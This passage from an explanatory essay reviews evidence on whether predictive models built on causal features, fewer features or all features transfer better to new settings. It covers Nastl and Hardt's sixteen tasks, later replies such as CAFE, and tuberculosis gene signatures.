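They trained many types of model on each set, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to handle a change of setting. They chose the best model by its accuracy in the original setting and then tested it in the new one. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both settings, allowing for statistical error. The models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with the causal features came last.

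Restricting a model to causal or arguably causal features also rarely reduced the accuracy it lost when the setting changed. With the causal features, accuracy fell significantly more than with the full set in seven tasks and less in only one, predicting death in hospital. That model was useless despite its steady accuracy, because it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. With the arguably causal features, accuracy fell about as much as with the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks.

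In all five tasks with features that were consequences of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting, even though such features should be especially risky, as the antibiotic dose example showed. Automatic searches for causes did not help either. Invariant causal prediction found no causes in five of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply it.

These results count against choosing features by causal knowledge, but they are weaker evidence against feature selection in general. Nastl and Hardt did not test features selected by an algorithm such as the lasso. The causal sets were tiny, and in seven tasks they contained so little information that the models mostly predicted the majority outcome. A model using the five most predictive of the 7,491 features, picked by an algorithm, would surely have predicted better in the original hospital data,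 and perhaps in the new setting too.

They did try 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Only a few did significantly better than the full set in the new setting, all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly. Those subsets all omitted the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, which is odd because the skill clearly affects the answer. Random subsets are a crude form of selection, but if most datasets contained a few features that ruin transfer, some subsets should have avoided them by chance and done better than the full set.

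This seems to contradict Aaronson and colleagues, whose income model with 102 columns did almost ten percentage points better in Texas than one with 702. Both studies used American census data, but Aaronson and colleagues gave each answer its own column and weakened the penalty on their regression until it kept nearly all the columns. Nastl and Hardt had 23 income features and tuned each of their models. Dropping columns may help mainly when there are hundreds of rare ones and little else restrains the model.

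Nastl and Hardt suggest why using all the features might work best. If the new setting contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same outcomes, the best rule for the old setting is also the best for the new one. A modeller should therefore use every feature that makes the rule more accurate. In simulations, they found that the setting has to change a lot before using only causal features works better than using all of them. Causal effects can also differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

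### Later replies

*When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the result to confounding, where a cause affects both the features and the outcome. If that cause is missing from the data, other features can act as proxies for it, as in Zuo and Wang's example.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) presents a method meant to learn short rules that hold in several environments. The paper tests the method on some of Nastl and Hardt's tasks and compares the selected features with their lists of causes. The method generally kept finding causal features as the rules grew longer, whereas the ordinary version could stop finding more. This is useful to someone who wants to understand the outcome, but it doesn't answer Nastl and Hardt's objection that causal features predict less well.

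*CAFE* (2026) tests transfer more directly. Its system builds new features from the original ones, using rough causal knowledge to decide which to build. The system kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance on California census data when it was tested on data from Texas, from Ohio, or from four years later. A competing system that builds features from correlations alone did worse than the original features in two of these three tests. Extra features can evidently hurt performance in a new place, at least when software generates them without regard to causes.

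The percentage of performance kept is a poor measure on its own. A model that falls from 80% to 75% keeps a larger share of its performance than one that falls from 90% to 82%, even though its final score is lower. CAFE uses causal knowledge to guide the construction of features, while Nastl and Hardt used it to discard them. The two results are compatible, since causal knowledge may be more useful for guiding feature construction than for deciding which features to remove.

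### Other differences between short and long models

Most comparisons between short and long models are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in more than length. People who build short models often choose the features by hand. If a ten-feature score by heart specialists transfers better than a 500-feature model by software engineers, the specialists' knowledge could be the reason. Nastl and Hardt's causal sets were also chosen by people who consulted medical and social research, but those sets did worse, so expert choice doesn't guarantee success.

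Researchers also test short models on new data more often, and later studies tend to leave out the models that fail. The Brazilian tuberculosis study included only signatures that had fewer than 30 gene transcripts and that at least one earlier study had tested on other patients. This was sensible for researchers who wanted a practical test, but if reviewers later collect such studies, they will find plenty of evidence that short signatures work and almost none about long ones.

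The size of the original study can also matter. The table lists four signatures from Turner and colleagues' comparison, with the number of people whose data the developers used to find the genes.

| Signature | Original number of genes | People in the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeney3 | 3 | 1,023 |
| Kaforou25 | 27 | 285 |
| BATF2 | 1 | 77 |
| Walter101 | 119 | 72 |

Sweeney3 was derived from studies in five countries, while Walter101 was derived from patients in one. Warsinske and colleagues suggest that this variety explains why Sweeney3 performs so well on new patients. If so, a 119-gene signature from the same 1,023 people might have done equally well. But BATF2 was derived from only 77 people in the UK and was still among the best four signatures in Cape Town, so a large and varied study is not essential when the signal is strong.

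Long signatures do have one disadvantage because of their length, which is that some of their genes may be missing from new data. Turner and colleagues could not always find every gene in their own data, partly because gene databases had changed since publication and partly because they measured only genes that code for proteins. All eight signatures with more than 25 genes lost at least two, while none with ten or fewer lost any. Walter101 started with 119 genes. A 51-gene signature kept only 39 and could no longer match its published accuracy, even on its original data. But Kaforou25 was still among the best four after losing two of its 27 genes, so a long signature can perform well with some genes missing.

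Researchers need to compare short and long models on hospital records, much as Maertzdorf's four-gene signature was compared with the 15-gene one. They would build both models from one hospital's patients and test both at another hospital. Such comparisons seem to be rare. Nastl and Hardt's hospital tasks come close, but they tested models across types of insurance, routes of admission or lengths of stay, not across hospitals.

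Choosing the second hospital for such a test is also difficult. A hospital that records all 2,410 features in Van Ness and Udell's heart-failure data will probably resemble the first one closely, which would make the long model look more portable than it is. At a hospital that records only half of them, the researchers would have to fill in the missing values, and the result would depend on how well they did it.
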